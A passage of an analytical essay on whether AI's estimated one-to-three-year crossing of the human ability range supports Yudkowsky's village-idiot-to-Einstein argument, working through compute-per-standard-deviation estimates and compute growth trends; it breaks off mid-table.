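# Does a crossing time of one to three years vindicate the village-idiot-to-Einstein argument?

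## What does the village-idiot-to-Einstein argument claim?

The village-idiot-to-Einstein argument holds that the least and the most able humans are so close together on the full scale of intelligence that artificial intelligence (AI) will pass quickly from one level to the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the picture behind it in 2008. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought it to a much larger audience in 2014 and 2015.

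Researchers have roughly estimated how much more computation a model needs to go from the bottom of human ability to the top. At the rate developers have recently been adding computation, this takes about one to three years, which is shorter than the decades chess programs needed but longer than the hours or days some people expected. Whether the figure supports or undermines the argument depends on what the argument claims, and readers have taken at least four different claims from one drawing.

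### The two diagrams

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky contrasts two horizontal lines. The first has only two marks, "Village Idiot" at the left end and "Einstein" at the right. He calls this the scale of everyday life, because people deal socially only with other people. The second has marks for a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein, all near the left, and the rest of the line is unmarked. Yudkowsky imagines things like a Jupiter Brain, a hypothetical computer the size of a planet, in the unmarked part.

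Yudkowsky recalls showing the picture to Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, at a conference in 2006, before he wrote the essay. Hofstadter thought it was wrong and said that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. He attributes the disagreement to a cultural gap, because he had encountered the Jupiter Brain in science fiction at twelve. He admits in the same passage that reasoning this way is generalising from fictional evidence.

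Yudkowsky's reason for the spacing is anatomical. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and what sets Einstein apart may be some minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky likens to "engine tweaks". He holds that the difference in brain design between the village idiot and a chimpanzee is far larger. The list of parts doesn't establish this by itself, since a mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum. The argument depends on the judgement that the remaining differences are small between two humans and large between a human and a chimpanzee.

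Neither line has a unit, and the essay gives no dates, no rate of progress and no forecast of when AI will reach any of the marks. The essay is about how far an ideal reasoner could outdo the best human one, and a drawing of distances was enough to show that.

### How a drawing became a forecast

Bostrom adopted the comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Miles Brundage (2015) reports that Bostrom suggests the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence, a system far beyond people in virtually every field. That claim is about distance, and Bostrom added one about speed in a TED talk the following year. He said that most people picture the village idiot at one end of the scale of intelligence and Einstein or the physicist Ed Witten far over at the other (the passage is reproduced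 in CSER's *Nick Bostrom TED talk*). In the transcript of the talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he then describes AI reaching the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, a chimpanzee after many more, and the village idiot after more still. He continues, "And a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten." The book is more guarded than the talk. Brundage quotes Bostrom as writing there that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded".

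Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, worked through the idea with numbers in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). He invents a scale of intelligence on which computers gain two points a year, then applies that rate to two different spacings of the marks on the scale.

| Level | Everyday spacing | AI arrives | Squeezed spacing | AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimp | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
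| Village idiot | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |

AI needs seventy years to get from the village idiot to Einstein with the everyday spacing, and five with the squeezed spacing. The technology is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from where Alexander places the marks. He calls the squeezed case a "moderate takeoff" and reserves "fast takeoff" for a rise that takes days or weeks. He gives other reasons why that could happen, namely that the same program could move to a much faster computer or start improving itself. So in one of the fullest statements of the argument, placing the marks close together gives a crossing time of five years, longer than the one to three years in the recent estimates.

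Many people remember a version with a shorter crossing time. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Alexander restates Yudkowsky's point with AI at mouse level in 2020 and chimp level in 2030. "For all we know", he writes, it could reach the level of an average Joe on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January. He presents this as a possibility and doubts it later in the same post.

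In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and pace of AI progress, set out the argument in order to reject it. As she states it, the brains of the slowest and sharpest humans are almost identical, so the range of human intelligence must be very narrow within the space of possible intelligence, and AI will therefore probably cross it "in a blink". Three days later, in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, she described the inference from similar brains to a crossing time of "not long at all" as a common argument.

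### Putting units on the line

Without a unit, nobody can say which gaps on the line are large. Alexander illustrates this with the encephalization quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimp is larger than the step from chimp to human as a ratio (a factor of five against three), but smaller as a difference (two points against five).

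Evolutionary time gives another spacing. By the figures in Alexander's FAQ, evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimps and about five million to get from chimps to humans. But his squeezed scale puts thirty points between rat and chimp and another thirty between chimp and village idiot. A scale proportional to evolutionary time would also move the chimp closer to the humans, which is not what Yudkowsky drew.

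Recent work on the question mostly uses ratios. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so four OOMs are a factor of 10,000. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations developers use to train a model, the stage at which it learns from data. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Because better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations, researchers also use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer uses ten times as many operations and a better algorithm makes each one ten times as effective, effective compute rises by a factor of 100, or two OOMs.

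The human range is the span of ability from a low-performing human to the best human, either in one skill or in general. Its endpoints need stating every time. Bostrom starts from the village idiot, while Alexander's overnight version starts from the average man, which leaves out the lower part of the range. The width of the human range is the number of OOMs of training or effective compute that separate a model at the bottom from a model at the top, and the crossing time is the calendar time AI takes to get from one to the other. If progress is steady, the two are related by a simple division:

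crossing time = width of the human range ÷ OOMs gained per year

Crossing a range three OOMs wide takes three years at one OOM a year and thirty years at a tenth of an OOM a year. Crossing it in three days would require progress of one OOM a day.

Fast takeoff means a very rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, but writers differ on how rapid it must be. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives "perhaps days or even hours" in its textbook. At the slower end, Leopold Aschenbrenner's chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, in *Situational Awareness* (2024), describes automated researchers making a decade of algorithmic progress, five orders of magnitude or more, in a year or less. A takeoff in his sense begins about where the crossing of the human range ends. The crossing and the takeoff can therefore have quite different lengths, and measuring one does not establish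 the length of the other.

All of these terms assume that mice, people and machines can be ranked on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, notes that even talk of exponential growth in intelligence depends on such a ranking, since a growth curve has to be plotted on an axis. If a system is far above people in one skill and far below them in another, it has a crossing time for each skill and perhaps none for intelligence in general.

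### Four claims in one picture

The *design claim* is that human brains differ little in design and that much greater intelligence is possible. Of the four claims, it is the closest to what Yudkowsky wrote. Genetics and comparative neuroscience bear on the first half, and the theory of what any physical reasoner could achieve bears on the second. The second half is more open to dispute. Brundage quotes the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks AI research could one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity that human intelligence may face as well. In that case, the line would end not far to the right of Einstein. The number of years AI spends within the human range is not evidence of how alike human brains are.

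The *relative claim* is that the human range is a small part of the whole range of ability that AI passes through. Testing it requires deciding where that whole range begins and ends and how to measure it. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* distinguishes performance on tasks people care about from the effort of building a machine that performs at a given level. The human range looks wide when measured by performance. In one year of the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, argues that in chess, mathematics and writing the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner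 than to the best in the world. These comparisons are evidence against a narrow range of performance, but the range could still be narrow in development effort, which is what compute estimates try to measure. If the range of possible AI ability extends without limit above Einstein, any human range is a small part of it and the claim is trivially true.

The *duration claim* is that AI crosses the human range in hours, days or at most weeks. The relevant evidence is the date when a system first reached the bottom of the range and the date when one first reached the top. Bostrom's "few moments" and Alexander's 2 January are versions of this claim, as are statements Yudkowsky made elsewhere about weeks or hours. Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance.

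The *warning claim*, which matters most in practice, is that the crossing is too quick for people to notice and respond. According to the forum post on the human cognitive spectrum, the breadth of the human range determines how long the world has between AI that matters economically and AI that threatens human existence. Alexander makes the same point with his two spacings. People get fifty years in the slow case, but only one in the squeezed case, to work alongside machines that are at least average but not yet Einsteins, test them and build institutions. Assessing this claim requires evidence of both the calendar dates and how long people take to recognise a danger, agree on a response and carry it out.

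### Where the inferences can fail

The argument usually goes that human brains are alike, so the range of human intelligence is narrow, so AI will cross it quickly, so nobody will have time to react. Each step needs a premise that is not in the diagram.

Grace disputes the inference that because human brains are similar, human intelligence must span a narrow range. She argues that the smartest humans may be better instances of the same design rather than products of a better one. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. An inventor whose home-made car is nearly as fast as the slowest of them might conclude that it will soon reach high speeds too. But nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already been done for a rocket car slowed by a broken fuel tank, and it hasn't for the home-made one.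 Grace puts the difference at "an afternoon of tinkering vs. two centuries". Her most extreme case is the brain of a dead person, which can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the level of a dead human long ago, but nobody took that as a sign that it would soon pass living humans.

Grace also points out that new harmful mutations arise in every generation while natural selection removes others, so some spread in intelligence will persist. People would differ noticeably in ability whether improving on the human design were easy or hard, so the spread reveals little about the difficulty. She allows an exception if the harm a single mutation does is closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly smarter human. Her objection shows that anatomy can't tell us how much development effort the human range spans. It does not show that the range is wide, and only measurement of AI systems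 can settle that.

Similar designs can also perform very differently. AI Impacts gives the example that human bodies share nearly the same design, yet the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

A narrow range does not mean a quick crossing if progress is slow. Suppose the human range is 3% of a road that takes seventy-five years to travel at a steady pace. The relative claim is then true, but the crossing still takes more than two years. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay that predicts AI will rest on a fairly simple core of intelligence, makes a related point about design. According to the commenter, a thirty-page guide could convey much of how modern language models work, but finding out what to put in it took many years of research.

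Speed therefore needs another source, which in most accounts is recursive self-improvement, where AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In Brundage's summary, Bostrom treats growth in intelligence as optimization power (the effort going into improvement) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving further). Growth jumps if the system itself begins to supply the effort. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's technical treatment of the subject, also makes returns on cognitive reinvestment the key issue. If the feedback is strong enough, AI could cross even a wide human range in days, so a narrow range is neither necessary nor sufficient for a quick crossing.

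How quickly AI crosses the human range then depends largely on where in the range the feedback begins. In an example from Alexander's FAQ, an AI makes its first breakthrough in AI research after nine days, and each later one takes about 10% less time than the one before. The waiting times form a geometric series (9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on), so the total never exceeds 90 days however many breakthroughs there are, and near the end of that period they arrive every second. But the AI in this example is as smart as Einstein when it starts. The feedback explains why AI would quickly leave the top of the human range, but gives no reason to expect it to pass quickly through the range. Expecting that requires assuming that AI well below the best human researchers already accelerates research a great deal.

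The argument's last step infers from a quick crossing that there will be no time to respond, but either can occur without the other. AI might cross the human range in a week, after decades of visible progress below it during which people had prepared. Or it might take several years and still outrun them, because legislatures and treaty negotiations are slow. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of the second possibility, in which the world would have to settle large questions far faster than its institutions were designed to. A crossing time of one to three years contradicts the duration claim as it stands, but the warning claim has to be argued separately.

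## How wide is the human range in training compute?

No developer has built one model to match the village idiot and another to match Einstein, then compared the computation that went into each. Researchers estimate the width of the human range indirectly, from two numbers. One is the spread among people, in standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit of spread and equals 15 points on an IQ test. About two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average, and all but about three in a thousand score within three. The other number is an exchange rate: how many SDs a model gains each time its effective compute grows tenfold. The width follows by division:

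width in OOMs = spread among people in SDs ÷ SDs gained per OOM

If people span six standard deviations and a model gains two for each order of magnitude of training compute, the human range is three orders of magnitude wide. If the model gains only one, the range is six orders of magnitude wide.

The method assumes that each tenfold increase in compute raises ability by the same amount. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) describes older research that gives this some support, in which developers had to multiply a model's data or size by a constant factor for each further equal drop in its error. But a drop in error is not a measure of human ability, so the number of standard deviations of human ability gained per tenfold increase in compute has to be estimated by comparing models with people. Estimates range from about one to about six.

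### Greenblatt's 1.2 standard deviations

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates the gain at about 1.2 SDs per OOM. He warns that the decimal implies too much precision and that he means "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars". He bases the estimate on four comparisons.

The simplest estimate uses exams. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, and both took exams for which the spread of human scores is public. Greenblatt converted each model's percentile into SDs from the average (the 84th percentile is one SD above it, the 98th about two) and subtracted. GPT-4 was ahead by 1.2 SDs on the American law school admission test, 0.5 on the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE, and 1.9 on a calculus exam, for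 an average of 1.2. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs, so the gain is roughly 1 SD per OOM. The gain varies a good deal between exams, though. At the SAT's rate, a range of six SDs would be at least 12 OOMs wide, and at the calculus exam's rate it would be between three and five.

The more recent evidence comes from the contest results of OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3. OpenAI trained these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, and the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, o1 was about 1 SD better than o1-preview, and o3 was about 1 SD better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks a similar increase from o1-preview to o1 is plausible.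 These figures again give about 1 SD per OOM.

But the second of those steps counts only the compute spent on RL. Suppose that o3's RL took as much compute as its earlier training on text, and that the text training was the same for all three models. RL would then have been about 1% of the compute for o1-preview and 10% for o1. Total compute would only have doubled from o1-preview to o3 while ability rose by 2 SDs, a rate of more than 6 SDs per OOM. The lower figure is probably more accurate for contest problems, since RL seems to drive most of the improvement on them. RL also helps largely by letting a model use longer chains of reasoning, so part of the gain requires extra compute each time the model runs.

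Brain size gives a much higher rate. People whose brains are 1 SD larger, or about 12% by volume, score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in brain size takes about twenty successive 12% increases, which gives 20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs of IQ per OOM. Greenblatt then lowers this to 3 SDs because developers normally increase a language model's training data in proportion to its size, so tenfold compute allows only about a threefold increase in size. Larger brains may also have disproportionately many synapses. If a brain 12% larger has 19% more synapses, he gets 5 SDs per OOM, although repeating the first calculation with 19% in place of 12% gives 4. His overall range is 2 to 6 SDs per OOM.

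Brain volume may also be a proxy for other things that affect intelligence. Ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers IQ in other ways, and harmful mutations could do the same. A commenter on *Scaling laws vs individual differences* notes that brain imaging predicts intelligence from much more than volume, and suggests that nerve fibre insulation and mitochondrial function matter too. If volume is partly a proxy, some of the 0.3 isn't an effect of size, and the true rate is lower. Greenblatt also mentions an error in the other direction, because larger models usually come with more data, while larger brains don't come with more experience to learn from.

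His last comparison is with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program trained by playing Go against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it rose from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best. That is a gain of perhaps 1.9 SDs for less than three times the compute, or about 4 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt treats this as too high and gives a range of 2 to 4, because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast and the final, larger version seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels. He thinks the rate might be closer to 1 without AlphaGo Zero's search through possible moves during a game.

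| Comparison | SDs per OOM | Width of a six-SD range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | about 1 | about 6 OOMs |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 in contests | about 1 | about 6 OOMs |
| Brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 | 1.5 to 3 OOMs |
| Greenblatt's overall figure | 1.2 | 5 OOMs |

The human range comes out wide in the comparisons that use language models and narrow in the other two. Greenblatt gives more weight to the language models, and brain size raises his figure a little. This weighting seems right for the crossing of the human range, because language models are the systems now crossing it. Whether compute measures any distance between two brains is a separate question. A virology benchmark that ranks models against human experts also supports a figure at the low end. The leading models rose from the 43rd percentile of experts with GPT-4 Turbo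 to the 94th with o3, a gain of 1.7 SDs in somewhat under two years. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, and at that rate the gain was a little under 1 SD per OOM.

Besides the 1.2 SDs, Greenblatt expects an OOM to give three times as many copies of the model, each running 1.25 times as fast. If the whole OOM went into ability, the gain would probably rise only to 1.3 or 1.4 SDs, since many of the improvements researchers find make a model cheaper or faster to run without making it more capable. The six-SD range would then shrink from 5 OOMs to about 4.5. A larger uncertainty is that Greenblatt made the estimate for a later stage, after AI has taken over AI research. An OOM may well add less at lower levels of ability, which would make the human range wider than his figure implies.

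### Ranks instead of standard deviations

Greenblatt also gives a version of the estimate that doesn't use SDs. In it, each OOM improves a model's rank in a profession twentyfold, for example from the 2,000th-best software engineer to the 100th-best. He thinks this holds at least within the top quarter of the profession.

The two versions differ because equal gains in SDs don't produce equal gains in rank. In a profession of two million people, the median member ranks one-millionth. Someone 1 SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, at 2 SDs about 50,000th, at 3 SDs about 2,700th and at 4 SDs 63rd. Someone at 5 SDs would be slightly better than the best person in the field. The first SD improves a person's rank about threefold and the fourth more than fortyfold, so a model that gains SDs at a steady rate improves its rank by a larger factor with each one.

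The choice between SDs and ranks makes a noticeable difference near the top. Going from the 1,000th-best of the two million to the best takes about 1.4 OOMs at 1.2 SDs per OOM, but 2.3 OOMs at a twentyfold improvement in rank per OOM. Greenblatt prefers SDs overall, but given how long AI has taken to cross the top of the human range in the past, he expects SDs to predict too fast a crossing and thinks ranks may be more accurate there. Using SDs up to the 1,000th-best person and ranks after that, the distance from the median to the best is about 5 OOMs, compared with 4.2 using SDs alone.

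He thinks that a twentyfold improvement in rank per OOM understates progress beyond the best human, because he believes the strongest Go program that anyone could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. He estimates that this program would be only three to eight OOMs past the point where programs first beat the best human. At the twentyfold rate, the lower part of that range gives far less than a billionfold improvement.

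### An exchange rate from single test questions

In item response theory, which psychologists use to design tests, the chance of answering a question correctly rises with ability along an S-shaped logistic curve. The curve's natural unit is the logit, an increase of one in the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Moving from a 10% chance to a 90% chance takes about 4.4 logits. On current tests of general ability, a logit corresponds to roughly 7 to 15 IQ points, so that move takes about 30 to 65 points, typically 50.

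AI benchmarks produce similar curves. A benchmark score plotted against the logarithm of effective compute usually rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off near the top. Most benchmarks take between half an OOM and two OOMs to go from 10% to 90%, and the average is about one. If the two kinds of curve describe the same thing, the typical question's range of 50 IQ points corresponds to one OOM of effective compute. That is 3.3 SDs per OOM, nearly three times Greenblatt's figure. People within three SDs of the average span 90 points, from IQ 55 to 145, so the human range would be only 1.8 OOMs wide.

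The figure of 50 points per OOM is a rough guess. Plausible values run from 25 to 100, so the same 90 points could span anywhere from 3.6 OOMs to 0.9. IQ scores from item response theory have an almost linear relationship with conventional scores from about IQ 70 to 145. That relationship breaks down below 70, because major disabilities make very low scores more common than a bell curve predicts. The link between the scales is therefore weakest at the village idiot's end of the range.

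One objection to the whole comparison is that benchmark designers choose questions hard enough to keep a benchmark useful for a while, and nobody publishes one that models have already mastered. The one-OOM average therefore partly reflects their choices. The comparison also sets a whole benchmark against a single question. A benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, which stretches out its curve, so the success rate on a single question probably rises from 10% to 90% in less than one OOM. Correcting for that would make an OOM worth more than 50 points and the human range narrower still.

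Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would settle the figure, which is to give real IQ questions to models of known effective compute and compare each question's curve with the one for people. The questions would have to be new, because models may have seen published ones in training. The closest existing work is Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project, which gives models an IQ test that is kept offline. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grew by about one OOM a year, that is 15 to 20 points per OOM, a range that includes Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 SDs, or 18 points.

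On the same test, Claude Opus 5 scores about 130 and Claude Sonnet 5, a model of the same generation, scores about 113. Opus costs 2.5 times as much per token. If price is proportional to model size, and training compute grows with the square of size, Opus took about six times the training compute, so the 17-point gap implies roughly 21 points per OOM. This estimate is also well below 50, but it is weak evidence because developers often train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, which could narrow the gap.

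A defender of the higher figure can reply that models are uneven. Compared with people who get the same overall score, they master some kinds of question much earlier and others much later, so the score on a whole test climbs more slowly than ability on any one question. This is probably true, and it explains much of the difference between the estimates. An AI may cross the human range in a single skill within two OOMs, but take five to get from the bottom of the range in its first skill to the top in its last. The exams in Greenblatt's comparison are also whole tests. Which rate to use depends on whether the question is about one skill or about general ability, and the village idiot and Einstein were meant to represent general ability.

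### Widths from neurons and from Go

tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, reached a narrower range from neuron counts. The pseudonymous writer starts from the largest published estimate of how much people vary in the number of neurons in the cortex, an SD of 17%. Brain volume accounts for perhaps 5% of the variation in test scores, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. If neuron count were the only thing that made people differ in intelligence, its SD would have to be 1/0.22, or about 4.5, times as large to produce the differences we see. That is 76%. The most able person among ten billion would be about 6.5 SDs above the median and would have 1 + 0.76 × 6.5, or about six, times the median number of neurons. A language model with six times as many parameters needs about 36 times the compute to train well, so the distance from a median human to a genius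 of world-historical rank is about 1.5 OOMs.

tickybob calls this a toy model. One of its faults matters a good deal here: it adds 76% of the median for every SD above average and so has to subtract 76% for every SD below. Someone 1.3 SDs below the median, at an IQ of about 80, would have no neurons at all. The calculation can't be extended to the bottom of the human range.

A commenter on tickybob's post suggested that the factors that make a brain work well may multiply one another, which would give the underlying quantity a long upper tail instead of a bell curve. tickybob answered that test scores look close to a bell curve. Another commenter pointed out that test publishers rescale raw results to produce one, so the shape of the scores isn't evidence of the underlying distribution. If each SD multiplies the neuron count by 1.76 instead of adding 76% of the median, the genius has 39 times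 the median number, and the distance between them becomes 3.2 OOMs of compute, about double the additive figure. The range from three SDs below the median to three above comes to 2.9 OOMs, and the neuron count can't be negative.

Go gives an estimate of the human range that doesn't rely on brains or IQ. Players measure differences in strength by handicap stones, the extra stones the weaker player places on the board at the start. With hard training, a median person could perhaps reach a few grades into the amateur dan ranks, and an unusually weak player might end up about ten stones below the best in the world. Near the strength of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, doubling the size of the network seems to add about one stone of strength. Ten stones would therefore take ten doublings, a factor of 1,024, or about three OOMs of network size. If training compute grows with the square of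 network size, as it does for language models, the range is about six OOMs of training compute, but that rule may not carry over to Go. These inputs are all rough guesses, but they at least show that a game can give a range as wide as the language-model exams do, even though the AlphaGo Zero run suggested a narrow one.

### Who stands at the two ends

The spread among people, the other number in the division, is as open to choice as the exchange rate. The table below gives widths in OOMs for five pairs of endpoints. The first two come from Greenblatt's examples and assume a profession of two million people.

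| From | To | Spread | At 1.2 SDs per OOM | At 25 IQ points per OOM | At 50 IQ points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median employee of an AI company | Its few best researchers | 3 SDs | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Median member of a profession | The best member | 5 SDs | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| IQ 55 | IQ 145 | 6 SDs | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Median human | The most able of ten billion | 6.5 SDs | 5.4 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
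| IQ 55 | The most able of ten billion | 9.5 SDs | 7.9 | 5.7 | 2.9 |

Only six of the fifteen widths lie between two and four OOMs, though the usual "two to four" is a reasonable middle. The width for a profession, 4.2 OOMs, is close to the gap of four that Tom Davidson uses in his model of AI takeoff. But for a reader who takes the village idiot and Einstein literally, the relevant width is in the last row, where Greenblatt's rate gives nearly eight OOMs.

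Measuring in SDs also makes the lower half of humanity as wide as the upper half, which not everyone accepts. In the discussion of *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, one commenter puts the gap in chess between Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and the median human at 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median and a dumb human. AI Impacts suspects that the range from mediocrity to genius is many times larger than the range below mediocrity, though it leaves open how much of this comes from learning and how much from general ability. If development effort follows the same pattern, it hardly matters whether the crossing starts at the village idiot or at the average person. Measured in SDs, however, moving the start from the median down to IQ 55 adds 2.5 OOMs at Greenblatt's rate.

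Another commenter in the same discussion argues that even a twofold difference in intelligence is extreme for humans, because the most intelligent person alive is only about 6.4 SDs above average. The twofold figure seems to come from dividing an IQ of about 200 by the average of 100. But an IQ of zero doesn't mean a complete absence of intelligence, so the ratio of two IQs has no clear meaning and can't be compared with a ratio of compute.

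The width of the range also depends on how we treat practice. In Go, the range is enormous if it starts with people who have never played, and much smaller if it covers only what different people could reach after long training. The village idiot in the drawing differs from Einstein in native ability, but most data on human performance, including exam percentiles and contest ratings, mix ability with study. This tends to make the human range look wider than the drawing was meant to show.

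### Measuring without an exchange rate

All these calculations assume that intelligence can be measured on a scale with equal steps. The essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from Notes from the Circus, objects that nobody has justified this assumption. It quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence as a measurable capacity "is what the tests test". The objection has force against any width based on IQ points, because test publishers set the size of an IQ point by where people rank in the population. One SD near the average may therefore not be the same difference in intelligence as one SD near the top.

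This objection is weaker against the idea that the human range has a width at all. A researcher could measure the width on a given task by finding one model that performs like the human at the bottom and another that performs like the human at the top, then comparing their effective compute. The steps need to be equal only if the researcher wants to predict a whole crossing from part of it.

Missing data makes the human range in training compute hard to measure. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, published by the research group Epoch AI, left out o1 and many of the other best models because Epoch had no estimate of their compute. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares compute with the length of tasks that models can complete, using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It lacks compute figures for o1, o3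 and several models from Google and Anthropic. Among the models it covers, those with ten times the training compute can complete tasks about five times as long, but the fit is loose, and release date predicts task length better than compute does.

That result can still serve as another exchange rate. Doubling the length of the tasks may be worth about 0.7 SDs among software engineers, though this is a wild guess. A fivefold increase is 2.3 doublings, so an OOM of training compute would be worth about 1.6 SDs and a range of six SDs would be 3.7 OOMs wide. This width is in raw training compute, whereas the earlier rates for language models are in effective compute. Denain found that newer models outperform older ones trained with the same amount of compute, so some of the gain attributed to compute in this comparison came from better algorithms. The crossing time is therefore this width divided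 by the growth rate of raw compute alone, since using the growth rate of effective compute would count the better algorithms twice.

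## How does that width become one to three years?

The crossing time is the width of the human range divided by the number of OOMs that AI developers gain in a year. Researchers usually report growth as a multiple, which has to be converted into OOMs first. If developers use five times as much training compute each year, they gain 0.70 OOMs a year, because 10 to the power of 0.70 is 5. Algorithms that improve threefold a year add another 0.48, for a total of 1.18 OOMs, or fifteenfold growth in effective compute. The table gives the crossing times for widths of two and four OOMs.

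| Growth per year | OOMs per year | Crossing two OOMs | Crossing four OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute 5×, no better algorithms | 0.70 | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| Training compute 5×, algorithms 3× | 1.18 | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| Training compute 5×, algorithms 6× | 1.48 | 1.4 years | 2.7 years |

Growth in training compute alone gives a crossing time of about three to six years. The estimate falls to roughly one to three years only if algorithms also improve, and their rate of improvement is much less certain than the growth of compute.

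The crossing time depends just as much on the width chosen. The range from an IQ of 55 to the most able of ten billion people is 7.9 OOMs at Greenblatt's rate and 2.9 OOMs at 50 IQ points per OOM. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, AI would cross it in 6.7 and 2.5 years, respectively. The width based on task length is 3.7 OOMs of raw training compute, which would take 5.3 years to cross at 0.70 OOMs a year.

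### How fast training compute grows

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's regularly updated dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026). The 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold makes little difference here. With algorithms improving threefold a year, crossing four OOMs takes 3.7 years at the low end of the interval and 3.2 at the high end.

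It is less clear whether the trend still holds for the newest models, because companies seldom publish how much training compute they use. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still the one for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and xAI released that model in July 2025. Epoch AI appears to list no training compute for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a closed Google model from May 2026. Applying the fivefold rate to the closed models of 2026 is therefore largely an extrapolation.

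There are signs that growth in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, on text, has paused. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the lack of larger pretraining runs to a shortage of chips and to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance. Epoch researchers expected GPT-6 to resume the trend by using more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. If training compute stopped growing, the crossing time would depend on algorithms alone. At a threefold improvement a year, two to four orders of magnitude would take 4.2 to 8.4 years.

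Most of the growth so far has come from higher spending. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance as the year before. Multiplying the two gives roughly the fivefold growth, with spending accounting for about three quarters of it, measured in OOMs. Anyone who bases a crossing time on this trend assumes that companies will keep more than tripling spending on their largest training runs every year until AI reaches the top of the human range.

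Frontier training runs have also grown longer, by about 1.4-fold a year according to Epoch AI, which expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If nothing replaced that growth, training compute would rise about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and crossing four OOMs with threefold algorithmic progress a year would take 3.9 years instead of 3.4.

The supply of chips could slow growth further. The leading companies have expanded their computing power faster than the world's total stock of AI compute has grown because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI expects that within a few years their growth may depend more directly on total chip production. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, with algorithms still improving threefold a year, four OOMs would take 4.6 years.

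### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year. Many calculations put the reduction at threefold a year. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth consider that figure too conservative. The essay's own best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. That estimate includes the later stages of training, such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

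That interval makes a large difference to the crossing time, as the next table shows. Training compute grows fivefold a year in every row.

| Algorithmic progress per year | OOMs per year in all | Crossing two OOMs | Crossing four OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
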